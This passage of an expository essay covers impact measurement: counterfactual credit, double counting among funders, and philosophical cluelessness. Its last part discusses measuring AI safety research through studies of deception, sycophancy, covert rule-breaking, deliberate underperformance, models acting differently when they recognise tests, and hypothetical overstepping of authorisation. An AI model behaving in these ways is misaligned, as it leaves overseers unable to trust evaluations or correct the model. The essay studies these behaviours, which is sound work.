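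The answer will usually be a range. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a rival would have been six months behind the vaccine's inventor, a 30 percent chance of two years and a 20 percent chance of ten. The expected delay is

$$0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 10 = 2.85 \text{ years}$$

or 28,500 deaths prevented. The ten-year possibility accounts for 20,000 of them, although it is the least likely of the three. People who agree about what a discovery was worth can therefore disagree widely about its effect, as they do over who would otherwise have developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers.

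Acceleration can also do harm. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy and release GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI at first held back. The first release does all the damage, but he assigns each person a tenth of it because the other nine would have released the model anyway. However, if the second person was three months behind the first, the first person caused three months of damage that would not otherwise have occurred.

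### Reporting a result that several funders paid for

Suppose two foundations each give $500,000 to a vaccination campaign that could not have gone ahead without both grants. The campaign prevents 200 deaths. Each foundation reports that it prevented 200 deaths at $2,500 each, so someone who adds up the two reports will count 400. A government that reads either report may expect a second campaign to cost $2,500 per death prevented, when the full cost is $5,000.

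Yet $2,500 was the right figure for the second foundation when it was deciding whether to join. The first had already promised its half, so another $500,000 would prevent 200 deaths. It would be a mistake, however, to report that figure as the whole campaign's cost per death prevented.

Double counting is harder to spot when one organisation attracts another's money. In another of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $1 million on malaria nets, which persuades a foundation to add $400,000 that it would have spent on something half as good. The foundation's money would otherwise have done as much good as $200,000 of nets, so the charity's effect is worth $1 million + $400,000 − $200,000 = $1.2 million of nets. If the charity claims the full $1.4 million, it ignores what the foundation gave up. Even if it claims only $1.2 million and the foundation claims its own $400,000, the two claims total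 $1.6 million for nets that cost $1.4 million. The Shapley values are $1.1 million for the charity and $300,000 for the foundation, which add up to $1.4 million.

To avoid these problems, a funder can report the result of the whole project once, with its full cost and the names of everyone who paid. It can separately say what it thinks would have happened without its own money. If it also wants to claim a share, it should say how it calculated the share and which other contributors it included, since a split among funders gives no credit to the nurses or the government. Anyone adding up results across many funders should count each project once and ignore the funders' individual claims.

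The effect of the dispensers grant also has to be divided. Evidence Action raised about $12.7 million of the programme's costs from other funders, as it had agreed to do. If GiveWell paid its full $64.7 million, the others covered about a sixth of the total, so a split by money would credit them with a sixth of the lives saved and GiveWell with five sixths. The effect of either contribution could be larger or smaller than its share, depending on which dispensers Evidence Action would have gone without if it had not received that money.

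## Consequences too distant to measure

GiveWell counts the children who survive because of a water or malaria programme. Those children grow up, take jobs, vote and have children of their own, and no survey can follow everything that results. If an action's unmeasurable effects are much larger than its measurable ones, even perfect measurement may not show whether the action did more good than harm. Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*, which means having no adequate basis for judging which of two actions has the better total consequences.

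### Lenman's argument

The philosopher James Lenman set out the problem in 2000, in a paper called "Consequentialism and Cluelessness". He was attacking consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) give the core of his argument in steps, roughly as follows:

1. Actions that affect who exists later usually have enormous effects that nobody can trace.
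2. Many important actions plainly affect who exists later. A great many trivial actions do too, because they help to bring about actions of that kind.
3. All these actions therefore have enormous, untraceable effects, and the consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total.

Lenman concluded that consequentialism can't guide us, since it makes the right choice depend almost entirely on things we know nothing about.

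In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves shows how the second step works. Somebody walking home stops to help an old woman across the road. For the rest of the day, both of them are in slightly different places than they would have been, and they delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost always means a different sperm fertilises the egg. The helper has changed who is born, and therefore everything that person and their descendants will do.

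*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) cites a priest in the German city of Passau who reported that his predecessor, Johann Kühberger, had saved Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube when both were boys. If the story is true, a brave rescue led to millions of deaths. So did every earlier choice that put Kühberger on the riverbank, including his parents' decision to have a child.

Some philosophers had hoped that distant effects would fade, like ripples on a pond. Greaves replies that the number of people whose existence depends on an action grows with each generation. Others thought that the good and bad effects would cancel out. They do to some extent, but not enough. Suppose each unforeseen effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, independently of the others. After $n$ effects, the average distance of the total from zero is about

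$$0.8\sqrt{n}$$

With 10,000 effects that is 80 units, and with a million it is 800. If the foreseeable benefit of helping the woman is 10 units, the unforeseen effects will almost certainly outweigh it, whether they are good or bad overall.

### When the unknown effects are symmetric

Greaves accepts that we can never be much more than 50 percent confident that an action will turn out better than the alternative. But she argues that we can still compare actions by their *expected* value, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities.

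Suppose that a future dictator would do harm $H$. Let $p$ be the probability that he will be born only if you help the woman, and $q$ the probability that he will be born only if you don't. If $g$ is the foreseeable benefit of helping her, the expected difference that helping makes is

$$g + (q - p)H$$

For every story in which helping her leads to the dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which walking past does. So $p$ and $q$ are equal, the second term is zero however large $H$ is, and you should help her.

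Lenman had rejected this kind of reasoning because it relies on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should assign possibilities equal probabilities when we have no more evidence for one than for another. The rule can give the same possibility different probabilities depending on how we list the alternatives. If you know only that somebody is about to take a book from a shelf, the probability that it is red seems to be 50 percent when you list "red" and "not red", but 25 percent when you list red, blue, yellow and green.

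Greaves agrees that the principle fails as a general rule, but thinks some narrower version must be true, even if nobody can yet state it. Medical researchers start from something like it when they calculate the probability that a drug works, so anyone who rejected it entirely would have no reason to take a doctor's advice. It also seems to fit the case of the old woman better than the case of the bookshelf, because each story about helping her has an exact counterpart about not helping her.

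Other replies defend consequentialism without defending our ability to apply it. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman with a sceptic who doubts that we can know anything about the outside world. The sceptic's argument gives us little reason to think that there is no such world. A reply with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, similarly separates what matters from whether we can reliably tell what it is. These replies may rescue consequentialism as an account of what makes actions right, but a charity still needs some way to choose between actions.

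### When there are reasons on both sides

Greaves calls cases like the old woman's *simple* cluelessness and thinks they are harmless. She is more worried about *complex* cluelessness, which arises in a choice between two actions when three conditions hold:

- There are some reasons to think that the unforeseen consequences of the first action would tend to be substantially better.
- There are some reasons to think the same of the second.
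- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her main example is paying for mosquito nets. Charity evaluators mostly count the young children whose deaths the nets prevent. But saving children also affects the size of the population, and the consequences for everyone else could be larger than the benefit to the children.

Saving children's lives could make the later population larger or smaller, because parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer of them. Mogensen cites several studies in which fewer births offset the lives saved, and others in which they offset only some of them. Suppose nets save 1,000 children. If parents then have 700 fewer babies, the population will be 300 larger than without the nets, but if they have 1,200 fewer, it will be 200 smaller. It is also unclear whether a larger or smaller population would be better. A larger population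 puts more strain on land and wildlife, but it also contains more people who might invent something useful. Some philosophers think an extra person with a good life makes the world better in itself.

There may be political effects too. Greaves mentions Emily Clough's 2015 worry that when foreign donors pay for health services, governments provide fewer of them and citizens stop demanding them. One could also argue that healthier citizens demand more from their governments.

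These arguments have no exact counterparts on the other side. The case that the world has too many people rests on different evidence from the case that it has too few, so the two don't have to be equally probable just because neither is conclusive. In the formula above, $q - p$ is no longer zero, and we don't know whether it is positive or negative.

Greaves is unsure how much this should trouble us. The same three conditions hold when a government decides whether to go to war or a student chooses a degree, and most people make such choices without feeling paralysed. Perhaps donors worry too much, or perhaps her conditions don't describe what bothers them.

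### Two objections

Yim (2019) argues in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, so cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The old woman's case shows why somebody might think so. Helping her may encourage passers-by to be kinder, or it may make a driver late and careless. There are specific reasons on both sides, and nobody knows exactly how to weigh them. If $H$ is 100 million, a difference of one in a million between $p$ and $q$ is worth 100 units, ten times the benefit of helping her across.

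It seems better to treat the distinction as a matter of degree. The degree depends on how far the specific reasons could plausibly move the expected value, compared with the benefit we can foresee. We have almost nothing to go on beyond the foreseeable benefit in the old woman's case, whereas for the nets there is a large and unsettled body of research on how child survival affects population.

Lenman also faces an objection from statistics. Burch-Brown (2014), in *Clues for Consequentialists*, argues that we have good reason to follow patterns of action that tend to have better consequences, even though we can't predict where any one action will lead. Suppose that each kind act does 1 unit of good on average, but that chance effects make the result vary with a standard deviation of 100 units. A single act then has only a 50.4 percent chance of turning out well. If people do 100,000 such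 acts, and the chance effects are independent, the total has a 99.9 percent chance of being positive.

This is a good answer to Lenman if the unforeseen effects are random, but not if they tend in one direction. If each net also did 3 units of harm on average, through some route nobody had thought to study, handing out more nets would only make it more certain that the total was negative. Similarly, a larger sample did not remove the selection effect in the tutoring course.

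### Probabilities that cover a range

When evidence is this mixed, many philosophers think settling on one probability would be arbitrary. They instead represent a person's beliefs with a set of probabilities, which they call *imprecise*.

Suppose a trial shows that a programme does 10 units of good in the near term, but the evidence about its long-run effects is so mixed that one could reasonably value them at anything from −50 to +80. The total could then be anywhere from −40 to +90, so we can't tell whether the programme is better than doing nothing, even if we measure the near-term gain more accurately. The whole range would be positive only if the near-term gain were more than 50.

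If the programme and doing nothing were exactly equal, an extra unit of benefit would make the programme better. But raising the gain from 10 to 11 only moves the range to −39 to +91, which still includes zero. Greaves makes a related point with Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't choose between two equally good options. It could have picked either without worrying. In complex cases we don't know that the options are equally good, which may be why an arbitrary choice feels uncomfortable.

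The decision then depends on what rule we use to choose when the range includes zero.

| Rule | What it requires | Verdict on a range of −40 to +90 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Reject an option only if another is better on every estimate | Running the programme and doing nothing are both permissible |
| Greaves's restrictive rule | Reject an option if another is better on any estimate | Neither is permissible |
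| Worst case | Choose the option with the best worst estimate | Do nothing, because 0 is better than −40 |

Mogensen argues that we can't rule out maximality. He compares nets with Make-A-Wish, an American charity that arranges treats for very ill children at an average cost of about $7,500 each. GiveWell estimated in 2018 that nets could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Yet Mogensen thinks the distant effects of the nets are so unclear that some reasonable estimate must favour Make-A-Wish. If so, maximality allows someone who cares only about doing the most good to give to either.

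Part of Mogensen's reason is how much the future could contain. He cites a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. By that estimate, a change in risk 100 million times smaller would be worth at least one life, and nobody can say whether donating nets raises or lowers the risk by that much. Mogensen expects the same difficulty for projects that aim directly at the distant future, because there is so little evidence that they work.

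Mogensen admits that he can't prove the range must be so wide, and that he is inclined to think nets are the better choice. Maximality also has a known problem, which he takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose one bet pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. If the chance of rain could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent, each bet is worth between −$5 and +$10, so under maximality you may refuse them one after the other, even though taking both guarantees a gain of $5.

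Another objection is that the ends of the range are arbitrary. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that there is no sharp line between reasonable and unreasonable probabilities. If the lowest reasonable estimate of the long-run effect were −9, the programme's total would be positive across the whole range, but at −11 it would not be. It seems odd for a decision to depend on whether one extreme estimate barely counts as reasonable.

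### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Recent work has added another reason for wide ranges: we know we haven't thought of everything. Philosophers call this *unawareness*. Someone judging the steam engine in 1780 couldn't have sensibly estimated its effect on the climate, because nobody had yet suggested that burning coal might have one.

We can add a catch-all item to our list of possibilities to cover those we haven't thought of, but there is no principled way to decide how probable it is. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this unawareness should make our probabilities very imprecise. It replies to a 2021 paper in which Greaves and William MacAskill doubted that any plausible degree of imprecision would defeat the case for *longtermism*, roughly the view that an action's effects on the distant future matter more than its nearer ones. Kollin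 and colleagues think this is overconfident. Even if we knew that some distant event would be bad, our attempts to prevent it could backfire. For instance, reducing stocks of nuclear weapons could weaken deterrence, and research meant to prevent pandemics could help someone make a weapon.

This argument is convincing that exact probabilities are hard to give, but less convincing about the direction of the error. If we know nothing about the missing possibilities, they may be as symmetric as the stories about the old woman, and Greaves's first reply would then apply to them. Anyone who disagrees has to explain why such complete ignorance shouldn't count as a simple case.

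### Using a single best estimate anyway

One response is to pick the most reasonable number and act on it. Greaves calls this the sceptic's response and says it may be correct. With a best estimate of +15 for the long-run effect, the programme is worth 25 in total, so it is better than doing nothing. Somebody who read the same evidence but had a best estimate of −20 would get a total of −10 and should refuse to fund it.

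*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) describes the discomfort without giving up single estimates. On this account, a clueless person has a probability, but it is fragile, meaning it could easily change. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues against always having a single estimate. In his view, we should sometimes say that neither outcome is more likely and that they aren't equally likely either.

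Anyone who uses best estimates has reason to measure near effects, because they count directly toward the total. If a survey cut the estimated gain from 10 to 4, the total would fall from 25 to 19. The total would still be positive, so the survey would change the decision only if another use of the money was worth between 19 and 25. A study of how nets affect birth rates might be a better use of research money, since it could change the long-run estimate by much more.

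Measuring near effects is less useful to somebody who keeps the whole range and follows maximality. Suppose a survey finds that the programme saved only a third as many children as its staff believed, much as surveys of the chlorine dispensers found far fewer users. Any distant effects of saving those children would also shrink to a third, so the range of −40 to +90 would become about −13 to +30. The funder would know more about the size of the effect, but the range would still include both harm and benefit, so the survey wouldn't help them judge whether the effect was good.

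### Setting aside what we are clueless about

Most people would say that the donor should simply ignore the distant effects and buy the nets. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this intuition into a theory, which they call *bracketing*. They give invented values to the choice between nets and a wish:

| Gift | Child at risk of malaria | Child who gets a wish | Later generations, if resources run out | Later generations, if they don't |
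|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| A wish | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

If the donor pays for the wish, the chance that resources run out is 30 percent, so the gift is worth 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. If the donor buys nets, the chance could be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent, because the population may grow, so the nets are worth between −60 and 15. It is unclear which gift is better only because the calculation includes later generations; without them, the nets are worth ten times as much as the wish.

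Kollin and colleagues reject the obvious method, which is to drop each person for whom we can't tell which option is better and add up the effects on everyone else. Their objection is that it can recommend an option that is certain to do less good. Suppose the first option gives 1 unit of benefit to Anna and 10 to either Ben or Chloe, but we don't know which. The second gives Anna nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Chloe the first would have missed. We can't tell which option is better for Ben or for Chloe, so we drop them both and choose the first option because it is better for Anna. It produces 11 units in total, while the second was certain to produce 20.

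They prefer to find the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear, and to judge by those. For Anna, Ben and Chloe together, the second option is clearly better, by 20 to 11, so it wins. In the donor's case, the largest such group is the two children, so the nets still win. *Results: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, however, describes an entry that supports a version of the simpler method, on which an act is preferable if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

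Both methods can produce rankings that go in a circle:

| Option | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 1 | anywhere from −10 to 10 |
| C | 0 | 3 |

We can't tell how B compares with the others for Ben, so we go by Anna and prefer A to B and B to C. But we can compare A and C for both people, and C wins by 3 to 2. Somebody with these preferences might pay a little to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and end up where they started with less money. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by ruling out plans with a step that is clearly worse in total, then ranking the remaining plans as wholes instead of step by step.

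A harder problem is how to divide up the people affected. If we counted the child at risk of malaria and the later generations as one group, we couldn't tell which option was better for that group. We would then set the whole group aside, leaving only the child who gets a wish, so Make-A-Wish would win. Kollin and colleagues suggest fine divisions, such as short episodes in a person's life or small regions of space and time, which would avoid this result. But bracketing is supposed to replace arbitrary probabilities, so it is little improvement if it needs an arbitrary division instead.

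If bracketing is right, measurements of near effects are more valuable than on any other view, because those effects usually determine what we should do. But a commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, a forum summary of the paper, points out that when the near effects are unclear too, the value of gathering information can itself be set aside. Kollin and colleagues accept that their rule for plans may not always recommend gathering information when it seems necessary.

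### Keeping options open

A funder who can't tell whether a programme is good may prefer a reversible choice. Suppose the programme is worth either +90 or −40 in total, the chance of the bad case is between 20 and 80 percent, and research over the next few years will show which case is real. Waiting for the research loses 5 units of value, and the funder would then go ahead only in the good case.

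| Choice | Value if the bad case has a 20 percent chance | Value if it has an 80 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Start now | 64 | −14 |
| Wait for the research | 67 | 13 |

Waiting is better across the whole range, so the funder can decide without choosing a probability.

Research can guide a decision only if it arrives in time. A study might show within a few years how malaria nets affect birth rates, but not what a larger population will do to the world in 300 years. Waiting for research also has unforeseen effects, and children die of malaria in the meantime. Funders therefore have a reason to measure near effects that could change a later decision, especially early signs of lasting harm, but little reason to measure other effects.

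### Reasons that don't depend on total consequences

Lenman's argument may lead us to give more weight to other kinds of moral reasons, such as promises and duties to particular people. For example, a parent can decide to feed her daughter without knowing what the daughter's descendants will do.

This doesn't remove the problem, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, as Greaves points out. If their total value is unclear, the result of adding it to the other reasons may be unclear too. DiGiovanni's *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025) proposes bracketing here as well. Somebody who is unsure which moral view is right would set aside the views that can't rank the options and follow those that can. But the remaining views may not help a donor much, since ordinary morality leaves people fairly free to choose between decent charities.

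People who act from duty still need to measure near-term effects, because a duty to help somebody includes taking care that the help works. The doctors who prescribed encainide and flecainide owed their patients a treatment that would protect them, regardless of its consequences generations later. They believed the drugs did so until CAST showed that patients taking them died more often than patients taking a placebo.

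## Measuring whether safety research makes AI systems safer

CAST's researchers could count the deaths in each group of patients. Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, and the harm its funders fear most is an AI system permanently escaping human control. This has not happened yet, so nobody can compare how often it happens with and without a particular safety method.

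Researchers can still trace the steps by which a method would reduce risk. The method has to work in tests, the improvement has to last when people use the model, developers have to adopt the method, and the risk of serious harm has to fall as a result. There is plenty of evidence about the first steps but little about the last.

### Does the method work in tests?

To test a new training method, a developer can copy a model, train one copy with the method and leave the other alone. The unchanged copy shows what the model would have done without the method. This gives AI researchers an advantage over Cabot, who could not copy the boys in his study.

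*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, used this comparison. AI agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods that would correct ten failures in small open models, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, wrote up a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received its scores, and then tried again.

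Each failure had three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. On each one, the study measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

A model that went from 40 to 70 percent would have closed half the gap to 100 percent. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if a method fails to improve even one benchmark. The study also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

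Agents that try hundreds of methods against the same scores may find one that raises the scores and changes little else. Chen and colleagues therefore kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The best methods also did better in almost all of the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not carry over to other benchmarks.

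Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. The people proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the people closed 20 percent. But the two groups worked under very different conditions.

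| | Human researchers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at each failure | about 4 | about 150 |
| Could see scores and try again | no | yes |
| Time | up to 8 hours for an idea | up to 48 hours for each of five agents |
| Cost per hour | $150 | about $4 |

Retrying matters a lot when one weak benchmark reduces the whole score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the ability checks scored above zero, and the people had no chance to find out why and fix it. Taking the best of many noisy scores also favours the agents. If 150 methods were equally good, the highest score would be, on average, more than two and a half standard deviations of noise above their true quality, compared with about one for four methods.

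Chen and colleagues accept both points and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. The result is good evidence that agents can cheaply find methods that work on these benchmarks. Testing whether agents are better researchers than people would require giving people the same feedback and a similar number of attempts. In a fairer but narrower experiment within the study, 30 runs in which the agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which they chose their own direction.

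### When a safety score measures general ability

Companies often report safety progress by comparing a new model with an older one. The new model is usually more capable in general, and may do better on a safety benchmark for that reason alone. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave that name to the practice of presenting general progress as safety progress, and proposed a way to detect it.

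They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They then used principal component analysis, a standard technique, to find the weighted sum of these scores on which the models differed most. This sum accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between the models, and they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between each safety ranking and the capability ranking. The correlation is 100 percent if the order is the same and −100 percent if it is reversed.

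| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
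| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Pairs of general-ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent, so the top three safety benchmarks in the table are hard to tell apart from tests of ability. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, puts around half of the safety benchmarks in this group. More capable models did worse on sycophancy.

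An improvement on a benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be real, since a model that repeats fewer myths will mislead fewer people. But a larger model would probably have brought the same improvement, so it can't be credited to safety research. The test also applies only to comparisons between models, not between methods. The Brier score, which measures how well a model judges its own certainty, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy across models, yet it can still help to compare two methods on one model. A low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark good, because a score based on coin tosses wouldn't correlate with capability either.

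Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

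$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi} = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1.527} = 0.69$$

This beat five of the 21 models tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. R-Judge could therefore pass or fail Ren's test depending on the score used.

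Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models quite differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. An agent can do well on AgentHarm by refusing the task or by being unable to finish it, and the score does not distinguish between the two. Wang and colleagues had seen an apparent trade-off between these two benchmarks in their first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

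A review of 210 safety benchmarks, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), points out that ability can also make a model more dangerous. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) could not help anyone design a weapon, but a later model might. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), however, reports that safety training made agents much less vulnerable than general improvement alone would predict.

### Does the result hold in use?

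A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave well only in the test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason before acting about rules against covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 kinds of test unlike those used in training, the rate of covert behaviour fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

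But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and did so more after the training. Apollo and OpenAI also found that this awareness reduced covert behaviour and that its absence increased it, so they could not rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

A simple equation shows why this matters. Let $r$ be the share of tests that a model recognises, $a$ its rate of covert behaviour in those tests, and $u$ its rate when it takes the situation for real. The test measures

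$$ra + (1-r)u$$

but in ordinary use $u$ matters most. Suppose that o3 never acts covertly when it recognises a test. The table gives two invented explanations for the improvement that would produce almost the same measurements.

| | Tests recognised, *r* | Covert rate when it seems real, *u* | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 16% | 12.8% |
| After, if only recognition changed | 97.5% | 16% | 0.4% |
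| After, if both changed | 60% | 1% | 0.4% |

If the training only made the model better at recognising tests, it did nothing for users. But the model would then have to recognise nearly every test, which seems unlikely, though it may recognise some without saying so in its written reasoning. If the training also changed the model's behaviour, covert behaviour in use fell to a sixteenth of its old rate, while the measured rate fell to less than a thirtieth. The study gives good reason to think that the training helped, but the size of the benefit in use is uncertain.

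*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an essay by GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky, describes the same difficulty. If training reduces the deception that researchers can see, the model may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when someone would catch it. Karnofsky compares this with Volkswagen, which programmed cars to turn on their full emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Independent testers could measure those emissions on the road, but nobody can safely test an AI system by giving it a real chance to take control.

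Developers can still measure more ordinary failures in deployed models. A company could randomly give half its users a model trained with the new method, then have reviewers read a sample of conversations without knowing which version produced them. This would work for sycophancy, which is common and easy to spot in a transcript, but less well for deception, because reviewers could mistake a convincing lie for an honest answer.

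Chen and colleagues did not run such a trial or check whether the gains survive further training on other tasks, which most models go through before release. Short tests also miss harms that build up over a long exchange. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes testing people and models together to see which harmful tasks they can accomplish. Comparing their results with those of people working without a model would show how much the model adds.

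### Do developers adopt it?

A method can't make a released model safer if no developer uses it. Papers and citations are outputs, and they are weak evidence of adoption. Decisions about what to release are better evidence, although companies seldom explain them in public.

Suppose a company cancels the release of a model after internal tests in which it sometimes went beyond what it was authorised to do. Safety testing would then seem to have affected which model the public could use.

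It would be harder to say how much difference the tests made. The company might also have had commercial reasons, or its staff might have noticed the problem in everyday use. Process tracing would help, because dated messages showing that the launch was on schedule until the results arrived would be strong evidence that the tests mattered. The effect on harm also depends on whether the company's staff keep using the model internally and whether its customers turn to another model, which might be safer or less safe.

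Outsiders see a biased sample of launch decisions. A cancelled launch makes the news, but a company has little reason to announce that it overruled a worrying test or that a researcher fixed a problem months earlier. Counting cancelled launches could therefore make safety testing look more or less influential than it is.

The effect of a new training method depends on what the developer would have used otherwise. Chen and colleagues had a less capable Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, choose training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples brought that version's score to 65 percent on a measure of good behaviour in simulated conversations. The released version, which had Anthropic's usual safety training, scored 72 percent. Replacing the usual training with the new method would therefore have produced a slightly worse model on this measure, though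 perhaps much sooner and for less money. Chen and colleagues did not test whether adding the method to the usual training would have raised the score above 72 percent.

Adopting a safety technique can have side effects. RLHF, for instance, made models more useful as well as better behaved, and researchers disagree about whether it also sped up the development of dangerous models.

### Does the risk of serious harm fall?

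Even a long series of clean tests leaves room for rare failures. Suppose that a model fails with probability $p$ on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find how high $p$ could plausibly be, set this probability to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

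$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ independent tests produce no failures, the *rule of three* gives an approximate 95 percent upper confidence limit of $3/n$ for the true failure rate. If the true rate were higher than that, at least one failure would have turned up more than 95 percent of the time.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
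|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A developer whose model holds a million conversations a day would need about three million trials without a failure to show that it probably fails no more than once a day, which would still be far too often if a failure could cause a catastrophe. If one trial failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would rise from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, where $n$ is the number of trials.

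The rule also assumes that the trials resemble the model's later use. If a failure happens only when an agent has access to a bank's payment system, and no test included one, then three million clean trials provide no evidence about how often it happens. Attackers deliberately change the conditions by searching for a request that makes the model fail, which they can then repeat thousands of times. The assumption can also fail for each new version of the model, because the old trials tested a different version. If a model recognises tests, clean trials bound its failure rate only in situations it recognises as tests.

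Trials can also be less independent than they look. Suppose 3,000 trials consist of 30 scenarios run 100 times each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. The formula for villages that share a well divides the number of trials by 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5. The 3,000 trials are equivalent to about 59 independent ones, so the bound is roughly 5 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

Testers can do better than random sampling by choosing situations likely to cause failures. If 3,000 trials produce no failures, and each was 100 times as likely to provoke one as an ordinary conversation, the upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use falls from 0.1 to 0.001 percent. But the factor of 100 is usually a guess, and it may be far off for a failure nobody has seen. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a gap in their approach, because their agents can't work on a failure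 until somebody has built a benchmark for it.

Total risk can rise even while the failure rate falls. If a new method halves the rate but people use the model for four times as many tasks, the number of failures will double, and each may do more damage if the tasks are more important. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an openly impressionistic essay, argues that more capable models also follow their developers' intentions better on several measures, but that the improvement is too small for the higher stakes. Safety research could still have done a great deal of good in that case, because without it the same growth in use would have come with the old failure rate.

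### Putting a number on the productivity of safety research

A regulator planning how fast AI development should go would want to know how much risk a month of safety research removes. Gan (2026) builds an economic model around this quantity in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, but notes that "Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard." Gan instead derives a value from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

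1. The group's worked example covers 18 months of development at full speed, from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. It puts the probability of losing control of AI in that period at 75 percent. With outside assessors and a cap on risk, it expects about 40 percent.
2. Gan converts each probability $P$ into a total hazard $H$ with the formula $P = 1 - e^{-H}$. The hazards are 1.386 and 0.511.
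3. He treats the stricter regime as a 12-month pause for safety research before development continues. The pause itself adds a hazard of about 0.018, so the research must reduce the rest from 1.386 to 0.493, or to 0.356 of its original size.
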